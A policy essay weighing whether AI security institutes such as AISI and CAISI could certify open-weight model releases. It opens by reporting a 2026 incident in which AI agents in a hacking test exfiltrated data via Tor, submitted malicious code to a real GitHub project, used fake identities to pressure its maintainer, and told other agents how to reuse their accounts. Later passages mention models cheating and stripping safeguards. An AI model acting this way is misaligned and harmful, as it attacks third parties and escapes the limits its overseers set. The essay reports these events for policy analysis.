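The example assumes that the examiners never have to stop testing. On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an AI agent in a hacking test had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent had created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

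AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents followed them. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

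AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. Its staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters to measure what a capable attacker could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened, and the alert came three days after the behaviour began.

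Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks. Other work continued, including the test of GPT-6 Astra. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how they design tests.

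Nine weeks without one kind of test is a minor problem for an institute that only gives advice. If releases had to wait for a certificate, the halt would have delayed every developer whose model needed that test, even though one company's model caused most of the trouble. If the invented office received 20 applications a year, a complete halt of nine weeks would leave nearly four extra models waiting. At that rate, the teams have room for only four extra models a year, so clearing the backlog would take most of a year. With 12 applications a year, the office would catch up in about nine weeks.

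Pressure from waiting companies might also affect how the examiners behave. AISI could shut everything down within an hour partly because no launch depended on it. A manager facing five impatient developers would have more reason to treat an alert as a false alarm, or to restart before the repairs were finished.

A law that made releases wait would have to settle in advance who does the testing if the certifier has to halt. A second institute or an outside laboratory could take over, unless it had the same fault. A shared fault is possible because other national institutes and some American evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. The certifier could also keep its tests separate. Larch-3's written virology questions need no internet access, so a fault in the hacking tests should not delay them.

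### What more money would buy

More money could close much of the gap. To handle 150 applications a year, the hypothetical office would need at least 25 teams, or 200 specialists. If each cost £150,000 a year in pay, pension and overheads, together they would cost £30 million a year, half of AISI's average budget before the October increase. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, because the office would need about twice as many technical staff as AISI has now and would compete for them with the companies whose models it tests.

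Computing costs depend on the attack budget, because to show that a safeguard withstands a $50,000 attack, examiners have to spend about $50,000 on each method they try. Undoing a data filter in a model as large as Kimi K3 might cost $20,000 to $75,000. Trying six methods would then cost $120,000 to $450,000 per model, or $2.9 million to $10.8 million a year for 24 models. AISI could afford that, but the upper figure would use up CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation.

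Better safeguards would make certification even more expensive. The institute could save money by running smaller attacks, but it would learn less. AISI warned in July that cheap tests may lead people to underestimate what models can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

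Automation would help most with reading the results. After the July incident, AISI's staff combined automated scanning with expert analysis to review all 122 runs. In October AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and find the parts that need a closer look. AI agents could also run routine fine-tuning attacks overnight. Certifiers would still need skilled people, since AISI's testers found ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards even after OpenAI's huge automated search. Attackers can use agents too, so as automation gets cheaper, certifiers have to allow for stronger attacks and spend part of the time saved on harder tests.

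Building new tests also takes staff time, and AISI spent thousands of hours on its first sets. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. This is a serious problem for researchers, who need tests that the best models can't yet complete. It is less of a problem for a certifier with a fixed limit, such as a rule that a model must not be able to break into a particular network. A model that breaks in fails, and the examiners don't need to build a harder network.

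Some delays would remain however large the budget. Larch needs time to retrain its model, and nobody can test the new version until retraining is finished. A study of how much a model helps beginners in a laboratory takes as long as the laboratory work does. Attackers who learn from each failure can't make all their attempts at once. Even a well-funded office with no queue would probably add two or three months between the end of training and the publication of the weights.

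That is a long wait for developers of open-weight models. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If closed models faced no similar wait, two or three extra months would widen the gap to its 2025 level. Businesses that build on open models would have to use models further behind the closed ones, but defenders would have more time to fix the weaknesses that closed models had already helped them find.

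## Whether gatekeeping would damage cooperation with developers

Much of what AISI learns comes from companies that are free to stop helping. Some people who want AISI to remain an adviser fear that giving it a say over releases would end that help. They argue that developers share models and sensitive findings with an institute because it cannot block their releases, and that they would share less if it could refuse a certificate. On their view, examiners would then have less information, which would weaken the tests on which the certificates depend.

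Gatekeeping could put much more than access to models at risk. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team of specialists in attacking AI systems who work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had shown AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. Testers can improve their next attack much faster when they can see why a filter let a message through than when they see only the answer.

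*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by CEPA, a Washington policy institute, reports that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. If developers stopped cooperating, the public would lose fixes like these as well as test results.

### Who makes the argument

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper written while ministers were drafting an AI bill that never appeared, gives the fullest version of the argument that gatekeeping would damage cooperation. It recommends making AISI an independent body by law, but not a regulator, because regulating would "threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body". It compares AISI with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which are respected for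 their measurements and do not regulate anyone. It argues that AISI needs operational freedom and limited political control to keep "a continued collaborative and productive relationship with industry".

The contributors included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors from Microsoft and Meta, alongside researchers and think-tank staff. The paper notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Companies have an interest in denying the institutes power over releases, but they also know best how they would react if the institutes had it.

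The paper also weakens its own argument. It accepts that companies often ignore voluntary codes when nobody monitors or enforces them. It therefore suggests that AISI should publicly report which companies comply, and that ministers might use AISI's evidence to punish those that don't. A developer that fears punishment would then have nearly as much reason to hide things from AISI as it would if AISI could impose the penalty itself.

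In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for a new regulator but acknowledges that companies might tell AISI less if they feared the regulator would use the information against them. Ritchie calls this concern serious, but thinks strict limits on what the two bodies share would answer it. Companies, Ritchie points out, already trust AISI not to pass their secrets to the competition and communications regulators. On this account, developers care more about who receives their information than about AISI's own powers.

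### AISI's statement of October 2026

On 22 September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and openly. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its part in this work. It said that rapid advances in AI had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now appeared while a model was still in development. AISI said it would help develop better practices and wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

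AISI did not say that mandatory requirements would be a mistake. The sentence may only describe its legal position, since civil servants cannot make law and would not normally announce that they wanted to. But the timing suggests that AISI also meant to reassure companies. It published the sentence on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that Britain would get its early access back, and nothing in it would have made companies hesitate to cooperate.

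People who accept the erosion argument can see the statement as sensible. AISI needs companies to describe problems in their development process that outsiders cannot see, and companies are more likely to do so if AISI approaches them as a colleague. The practices they agree on could then become formal standards that another body enforces.

Critics of the voluntary system can cite the same sentence, because AISI had just reported that practice was falling behind the risks and then offered the companies responsible more help without setting a deadline. In July, according to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute had described this gap between finding risks and preventing them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article for the Westminster magazine The House, Taylor (2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew, and asked whether it was still fit for purpose.

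MPs heard from both AISI and developers the day after the statement appeared. The UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who had left over safety concerns, gave evidence first. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they work with AISI, and AISI appeared on the last panel. In a November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation had made AISI's work possible and that the government must protect and strengthen it. The report also called for legal powers over access to models. The MPs evidently did not think these powers would destroy the cooperation, though they left open which body should hold the powers.

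### Why developers cooperate now

The erosion argument assumes that developers share because AISI is harmless. In March 2025, AISI's director said instead that developers submit unreleased models because they want to know about any dangers in their software, as reported in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025). Ritchie makes the same point more bluntly, describing AISI's work as a useful free service.

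If AISI could refuse a certificate, a company would still want to know about its model's dangers, but it could hire a private tester who would keep the findings confidential. Some of AISI's knowledge, particularly about weapons, is hard to buy elsewhere. Gatekeeping would therefore probably damage cooperation least in biology and chemistry, where companies have few good alternatives, and most in areas where private firms test just as well.

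Lacking the power to block releases does not guarantee an institute access either. AISI had no such power in September 2026, when it did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, apparently at the White House's request. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), published that July, reports that researchers had told MPs Britain could not count on continued access to the most advanced systems. A Commons committee reported the next day that even allies might not provide it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI faces growing competition from American nonprofits and other public bodies, which gives developers more choice about whom to give access.

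The objection is right that a foreign government could cut off an institute's access even if the institute remained an adviser. But becoming a certifier could still put that access at risk for a separate reason.

Goodwill may also weaken even if AISI's powers don't change. Ritchie observes that when AISI tells a company about a new danger, the company can no longer claim ignorance if somebody is harmed and sues for negligence. This hardly matters for a model with few dangers, but if a model is very dangerous, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to ask about the dangers. Ritchie concludes that a voluntary system could work well in good times and "then fail when we need it most".

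### Pilots and the aviation regulator

The best historical evidence for the erosion argument comes from American aviation. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

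The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a national scheme for reporting such near misses. It promised pilots some immunity from punishment, but they were reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. According to its circular on the scheme, the FAA decided to have NASA receive and analyse the reports because guaranteed anonymity would increase the flow of information. NASA had plenty of aviation expertise and no power over pilots. It took over in April 1976 and has since received well over a million reports.

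NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA doesn't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. Pilots sometimes call the reports a "get out of jail free" card, which suggests that they value the immunity as much as NASA's neutrality. Pilots got a trusted recipient and a lasting promise of leniency together, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

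The FAA's experience shows that people withhold information from a body that can punish them for it, even when that body offers some protection. It also shows that a government can repair the damage without giving up its powers, since the FAA kept licensing pilots and approving aircraft throughout.

A pilot can easily stay silent about a mistake that perhaps two people know about. Silence is riskier for an AI company, whose faults are usually on record in test results and messages that dozens of employees have read. But a company would also be harder to keep anonymous. Anonymity worked for pilots because thousands of them flew similar aircraft, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If a report described a fault in a new model with an unusual safeguard, readers could guess whose it was.

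### Investigators who can demand evidence but not punish

People who argue that gatekeeping would erode developers' cooperation tend to treat all legal powers as the same. Air accident investigation is a useful check on this, because investigators have strong powers to obtain evidence but no power to ground an aircraft.

Congress created the US National Transportation Safety Board in 1967 and initially placed it within the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. A 1974 law made the board fully independent, because an investigator may need to criticise the regulator. The board can subpoena evidence but can only recommend changes. Britain likewise keeps its Air Accidents Investigation Branch separate from the Civil Aviation Authority. Under international rules, the only purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

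Manufacturers willingly help the US National Transportation Safety Board investigate accidents. The board invites the companies involved to join as "parties" and lend it engineers, who often understand a damaged part better than officials do. It keeps the companies' lawyers and insurers out of the technical work. Federal law also bars people suing for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence.

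So engineers can still be cooperative when access is compulsory. Parliament could apply the same rule about lawsuits to AISI's findings, which would largely remove the reason to stay silent that worries Ritchie. However, a person harmed by a model would then lose useful evidence.

The comparison with air accident investigation makes AI testing look better than it is in one respect. Investigators arrive after an aircraft has crashed, when everyone in the industry wants to know why and no product launch depends on their finding no fault. A certifier arrives a few weeks before the launch, when the company has the most to lose from being frank.

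### What regulators get from companies that need approval

Medicine is a better match on that point, because a drug company cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it. In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed the drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found the evidence poor and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time.

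Merrell kept sending data, because it had no other way into the American market. But Kelsey learned from a letter in a British medical journal that some patients taking the drug had suffered nerve damage. She told the company that it seemed to have known about this and not disclosed it frankly. By the end of 1961, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and the application was still pending. In 1962 Congress required new drugs to be approved before sale, instead of letting applications take effect automatically.

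In that episode, the power to refuse approval led to a great deal of paperwork and saved many children, even though the company was not candid. If Kelsey had been only an adviser, she could have raised the same doubts, but Merrell could have sold the drug anyway.

Drug companies also routinely ask the FDA for meetings before expensive trials, since a trial that fails to answer the regulator's questions wastes years and a lot of money. This contradicts the claim that companies share less with a regulator that has the power to refuse them. A company talks to a gatekeeper when talking improves its chances of approval, and it will discuss its plans, methods and the problems it expects to overcome.

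A developer has much less reason to mention a problem that it hopes the gatekeeper will miss. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to several offences, including failing to give the FDA certain safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia, which the law plainly required. Prosecutors could punish the company, but by then patients had been taking the drug for years.

Boeing admitted in a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US aircraft regulator, the FAA, about MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. (A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.) Because of the deception, the FAA left MCAS out of a report that determined how airlines trained their pilots. Two crashes involving the software, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had a legal right to every relevant document, but its staff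 did not know what to ask for.

Regulators of drugs and aircraft also had decades to build rules on what a complete application contains. A certifier of open-weight safeguards would start without such rules, so it would depend more on the developer to point out what matters. The experience of established regulators may therefore make the early years of AI certification look easier than they would be.

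### The American gatekeepers of 2026

The events of June 2026 provide a small test within AI. The Commerce Secretary had just used export controls to stop Anthropic offering its newest models, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. If developers hold back from any institute close to a gatekeeper, they should have started to avoid CAISI.

Anthropic worked with CAISI's researchers on the repaired safeguards. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. In September, according to an American official, US government testers were getting new models before Britain's testers did. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the US government's exclusive early access to new models under the June order.

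The American government clearly did not lose access to models because of its power over releases, but companies may have become less frank with it. The June shutdown began with a reported weakness in one model's safeguards, so a company that finds a similar weakness in its own product now has a reason to fix it quietly before any official hears. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they have become less frank, because there is no record of the warnings they don't send.

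### What a legal duty can secure

A law could reliably secure some kinds of help from developers for the certifier but could do little to secure others. For Larch-3, the division would be roughly as follows.

| What the examiners need | How well a legal duty secures it |
|---|---|
| The weights | Well. A file either arrives or it doesn't, and the examiners can compare its hash with the published one |
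| Records of training and of Larch's own tests | Fairly well, if the law specifies the records and punishes false ones |
| Weaknesses that Larch knows about and has not written down | Poorly. The examiners may never learn that there was something to disclose |
| Help from Larch's engineers | Poorly. A law can make engineers attend a meeting, but they can still be slow and literal-minded |
| Early warning about models still in training | Poorly, unless the law defines the moment at which a duty to report begins |

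The EU's AI Act obliges companies to tell the AI Office how they manage risk, and a commentary on artificialintelligenceact.eu predicts that this will give the office unique information. The same commentary reports that the office's few technical experts face constant urgent deadlines, and that nobody is assigned to watch for new developments. The office could therefore have all the right documents and still be surprised. AISI partly avoids this problem through informal conversations with developers, which a legal duty to disclose would not replace.

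An example with invented figures shows why candour is hard to compel. Suppose that Larch's engineers know an easy way to strip the safeguards from Larch-3. If they tell the certifier, Larch must retrain the model and loses eight weeks, at €1 million a week. If they say nothing, there is a 30% chance that the examiners will find the method, in which case Larch would lose the same eight weeks and also pay a fine.

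On average, silence is cheaper for Larch unless the fine exceeds about €18.7 million, because 30% of €26.7 million (the fine plus €8 million) is €8 million. If the examiners had only a 10% chance of finding the method, the fine would have to exceed €72 million. The EU can fine a developer for answering an official request with incomplete or misleading information, but the maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million. Bigger fines or more skilled examiners would make silence less attractive. Real companies also worry about their reputations, and some have scruples, so they would stay silent less often than this calculation suggests.

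If the institute only advised, Larch could reveal the method and still release the model on schedule. The erosion argument is most convincing in this case. But the public gains little from Larch's honesty if the company then releases the model without fixing the weakness. Candour towards an adviser matters when the company also acts on the advice, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

A certifier could encourage developers to disclose weaknesses by borrowing from aviation. If Larch reported a weakness at the start, the certifier might reserve a place in the queue for a second test to check the repair, while treating concealment as grounds for refusal. Employees can also disclose problems that their company keeps quiet about. The former staff who spoke to MPs in October described their employers' safety problems, and the committee's report lists weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in British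 policy. However, whistleblowers tend to speak late, often after leaving, so they are an unreliable source of warnings about a model due out next month.

### Developers who want a certificate

Some of the largest companies have been asking for a verdict, though the erosion argument also assumes that companies see one as a threat. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that US stockbroking firms must generally join and that can fine or expel them. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act.

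OpenAI had earlier called for a stronger CAISI as the government's main evaluator of advanced models in a policy framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) comments that the framework reads as a list of obligations, but some steps have to come before others can work. A company can easily ask for a strong evaluator while the evaluator is still small.

Companies have reasons besides winning customers to want outside certification. A developer that is sued can show the judge that it met a recognised standard, which leaves it better placed than if it had received a private warning from AISI. A careful company also gains when certification delays its careless rivals. Large companies may have less admirable reasons, since they can bear the cost of paperwork more easily than small ones and may expect more influence over an industry body than over a government office.

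These reasons apply mainly to companies that expect to pass. A developer whose safeguards can be removed in minutes gains nothing from being tested for tamper resistance, and that probably describes most developers of open-weight models at present. The large companies' enthusiasm is also for tests of closed models, which they can fix after release, so it is weak evidence that they would welcome an examiner who could stop them from publishing weights.

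### The danger of depending on goodwill

An institute that can lose its access at any time may start to protect that access. Its staff might soften a sentence, delay an awkward report or choose a comparison that makes the company look better, and each decision could seem reasonable on its own. This can end in what political scientists call capture, where an official body serves the companies it is supposed to watch. The argument that gatekeeping would erode cooperation can encourage capture, because officials who accept it believe that annoying a developer endangers their mission.

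Some of the official language about AISI's work is friendly to developers. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, stated that AISI works "constructively with companies" and that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. It celebrated a roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI's testers needed to break them. It also acknowledged that every system tested remained vulnerable, which a less friendly writer could have led with. Ritchie similarly complains that AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos emphasised the model's increased abilities as much as its risks.

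Tone is poor evidence of capture, though. A press release reflects ministers' wish for good news, and a capability evaluation is supposed to describe what a model can do. AISI has also published findings that its partners cannot have welcomed, including how often their models cheated and which of them took unauthorised actions in July. No published case shows AISI suppressing a result to please a company. But a suppressed result would not be public, so this record is less reassuring than it would be if AISI had to publish everything it found.

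Career moves also tie institutes to developers. CEPA mentions that someone who helped set up AISI is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. Such moves are normal in a field with few experts, and they spread knowledge of safety into companies, but they also mean that an examiner may be judging a possible future employer.

Legal authority alone does not prevent regulatory capture. The FAA had full authority over Boeing and still relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the certification work. Fees can have a similar effect, because a regulator funded by applicants needs them to keep applying. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of AI safety testing. These would save taxpayers money but increase the risk of capture unless every developer had to pay regardless of the result.

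A legal right of access to the model removes one reason for examiners to be lenient, because a company unhappy with their findings can no longer deny them its next release. A duty to publish results on a fixed timetable would remove another, because examiners could not keep quiet about findings in return for favours. Even with both, examiners would still need help from the company's engineers, and so would have some reason to stay on good terms with them.

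### Whose cooperation an open-weight certifier would risk

These concerns apply differently to open-weight models. Examiners who have Larch-3's weights can attack it without Larch's help. They would mostly need Larch to be candid about how it trained the model, in case it had taught the model to hide an ability, and about which attacks its own staff had already found to work. If Larch's engineers knew a method that stripped the safeguards in two days and kept it to themselves, the examiners could spend their three weeks on methods that fail.

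The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are not known to cooperate much with the institutes. An institute that demanded tamper tests from Moonshot or Z.ai might well fail to get them, but it would not lose an existing source of information.

The risk lies with companies that release both open and closed models. OpenAI has published open weights and also gives AISI some of the deepest access it has to closed systems, while Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. If AISI refused to certify one of OpenAI's open models, the company might respond by sending fewer engineers to the next test of a closed one, which would harm AISI's most productive work. Before AISI refuses its first certificate, British ministers could reduce that risk by making early access to closed models a legal duty, but the engineers' help would still be voluntary.

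## Independence from governments' other aims

AISI and CAISI belong to governments that want other things besides safe models, such as investment, diplomatic influence and a lead over China. A certifier can take public money and report to a minister and still be independent, provided its verdicts don't depend on the government's other aims and outsiders can check this. If the same weights would get a different verdict when submitted by a company in another country, the certifier is judging something other than the model.

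### CAISI's other duties

NIST gives CAISI several duties that could conflict with certifying models impartially. Besides testing models, CAISI is supposed to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international standards. It also assesses adversaries' systems and the state of international competition.

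Suppose Larch is an American company and the EU's AI Office is thinking of investigating Larch-3. American diplomats could use a CAISI certificate to argue that European tests are unnecessary. If CAISI refused the certificate, it would give the AI Office a reason to act and so harm American interests that CAISI is also responsible for defending.

The duty to assess adversaries could bias verdicts in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose a Chinese company submits a model called Heron-2 (also invented), which scores 8% on the laboratory questions after the same attack, as Larch-3 does. CAISI could pass Larch-3 because its score is below the 10% limit and refuse Heron-2 because its margin of error extends above the limit. Either rule is defensible, and a reader who saw only one certificate would notice nothing wrong. To prevent this, CAISI would have to publish the rule before testing and apply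 it to every applicant. The people who mark the answers should also not know which model wrote them.

Even with these precautions, some of CAISI's verdicts would be easier to believe than others. If it passed Heron-2 or failed Larch-3, few people would suspect the Commerce Department of pressuring it. A decision to fail Heron-2 or pass Larch-3 might be just as accurate, but it would suit the department, so CAISI would need to show much more of its evidence.

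### The reports on Chinese models

CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official. CAISI appears to have published nothing comparable on an American open-weight model.

CAISI's September 2025 report on DeepSeek drew accusations of bias. Eric Hartford, who makes open-weight models, dismissed it as politics presented as science and objected that it contained no evidence of hidden backdoors. The second objection is weak, because a model can have poor safeguards without having a backdoor. But CAISI did go beyond safety by comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on cost and adoption as well as performance and security, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Cost may matter to a buyer, but it is irrelevant to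 a judgement about safeguards.

The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 looks more even-handed. CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and probably harder to hijack than others. Hijacking means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent carries out an attacker's task. CAISI reproduced some of the scores published by the developer, Z.ai, to check that it had set the model up properly. For mathematics it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5–10% lower.

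One comparison in the report favours the American models. In the safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI discloses this and warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between the products as supplied, but it doesn't show which developer built better safeguards into the weights, which a certifier of open-weight models would need to know.

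Other critics think that CAISI has been too soft on Chinese models, or too slow. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. Without them, the reports are closer to what a safeguards certifier would produce. However, nobody has explained the change, and if a certifier can change its scope without explanation, people will suspect it of doing so for political reasons.

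The former official writing in Just Security saw the institute test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The delay was perhaps not censorship, but a similar one would still harm a developer waiting for a certificate.

The same official defends the focus on China by arguing that Chinese developers publish far less about their own tests than American developers do, so government testing fills a gap. The GLM-5.2 report supports this, since Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. But the official also wants the findings to support legal restrictions on Chinese models, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the proposed standards, though nobody has written them yet. The proposed measurements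 include "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". If a certificate depended on that, Heron-2 could fail for its answers about Taiwan even if its virology safeguards were excellent.

CAISI's staff could probably test Larch-3 and Heron-2 fairly. The larger risk comes from the officials above them, who can choose which models to test, which results to publish and how to present them. When the Kimi K3 assessment came out in July, Lutnick cited it as proof that the United States still led in frontier AI. The minister responsible for a certifier would have to avoid celebrating a foreign applicant's poor results.

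### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Worry was growing at the time that advanced models could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, telling the newspaper that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

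Much of what politicians have since said about the pause comes from this one story. Republican senator Ted Budd cited it on 26 June in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna cited it in August. The government has not published any written instruction, so the details remain uncertain, but it doesn't seem to have denied the story despite plenty of opportunities.

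CAISI nevertheless published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July and, with AISI, its Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Most likely, the pause applied to reports on American models, or on models not yet public, and officials still allowed reports on Chinese ones. They may also have made exceptions case by case. Both July reports include American models' hacking scores for comparison, so officials evidently did not treat every result for an American model as secret.

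CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing the report on 17 July, the day it was published. Late edits are normal in official documents, and there is no evidence that anyone changed the findings.

The pause may have outlasted its stated reason. The White House finished the testing framework that the order required at the start of August, but in November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The July reports show that CAISI did not stop publishing immediately after June, but the description may be accurate for the months since.

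If officials did allow only reports on Chinese models, that is worse for a would-be certifier than allowing none, because readers would learn about the faults of foreign models and see American ones only as the standard of comparison. It may not have been much of a change, though, since most of CAISI's public reports on individual models before June were also about Chinese ones.

CAISI's leadership has been just as exposed to politics. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recounts that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department took details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website without saying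 why.

White House officials have also become more involved in CAISI's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage CAISI. It also reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to both men. In June, their offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. If the report is right, the people managing CAISI were also trying to control model releases.

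A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the move was needed. Supporters of closer ties think the change could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. Both could be right. Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on the June decisions about Anthropic's models, so an adviser in its position might willingly accept less independence in return for more influence. A certifier can't make that trade, because people would have little reason to rely on its certificates if they thought the White House had decided the results.

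### AISI between growth and security

AISI spent its first years in a department that also promoted AI investment. In February 2025 the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, opened his statement to the UK Parliament on AISI's new name with a plan to create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world". On the day the department first announced the name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services. So the ministers responsible for testing Anthropic's models were also seeking to work with the company.

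Kyle argued that growth is impossible unless the government deals with AI's risks. That is sensible as a long-term policy, because people won't use products they don't trust. It is less help in the short term, if examiners want to refuse a certificate to a company that has promised to build a large data centre in Britain. No public evidence shows that such pressure has changed an AISI finding, but AISI has never had to decide whether to certify a model.

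The shift of emphasis from safety to security showed how easily ministers could change what AISI tests, though it did not give them control over the results. Kyle needed only a written statement to put free speech and bias outside AISI's remit, and ministers could use the same power to remove fraud or virology from a certificate. But the narrower remit also keeps AISI out of arguments about political speech, where a government verdict would be much harder to trust.

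Kyle also promised that AISI would test models wherever they came from, "open or closed". According to Just Security, AISI published only on American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to get its own AISI assessment 17 months after Kyle's promise. AISI had good reason to concentrate on the most capable models, which were American, but its public record had the opposite gap from CAISI's. Joint tests are an easy way for each institute to cover the other's gap.

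AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 took it out of the department responsible for attracting AI companies but brought it closer to the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This gives AISI influence that CAISI lacks. If AISI issued certificates, Leung could be advising the prime minister on the political damage from a refusal that Leung's colleagues had recommended.

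### A regulator that promoted reactors

Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged private companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed the stations as safe.

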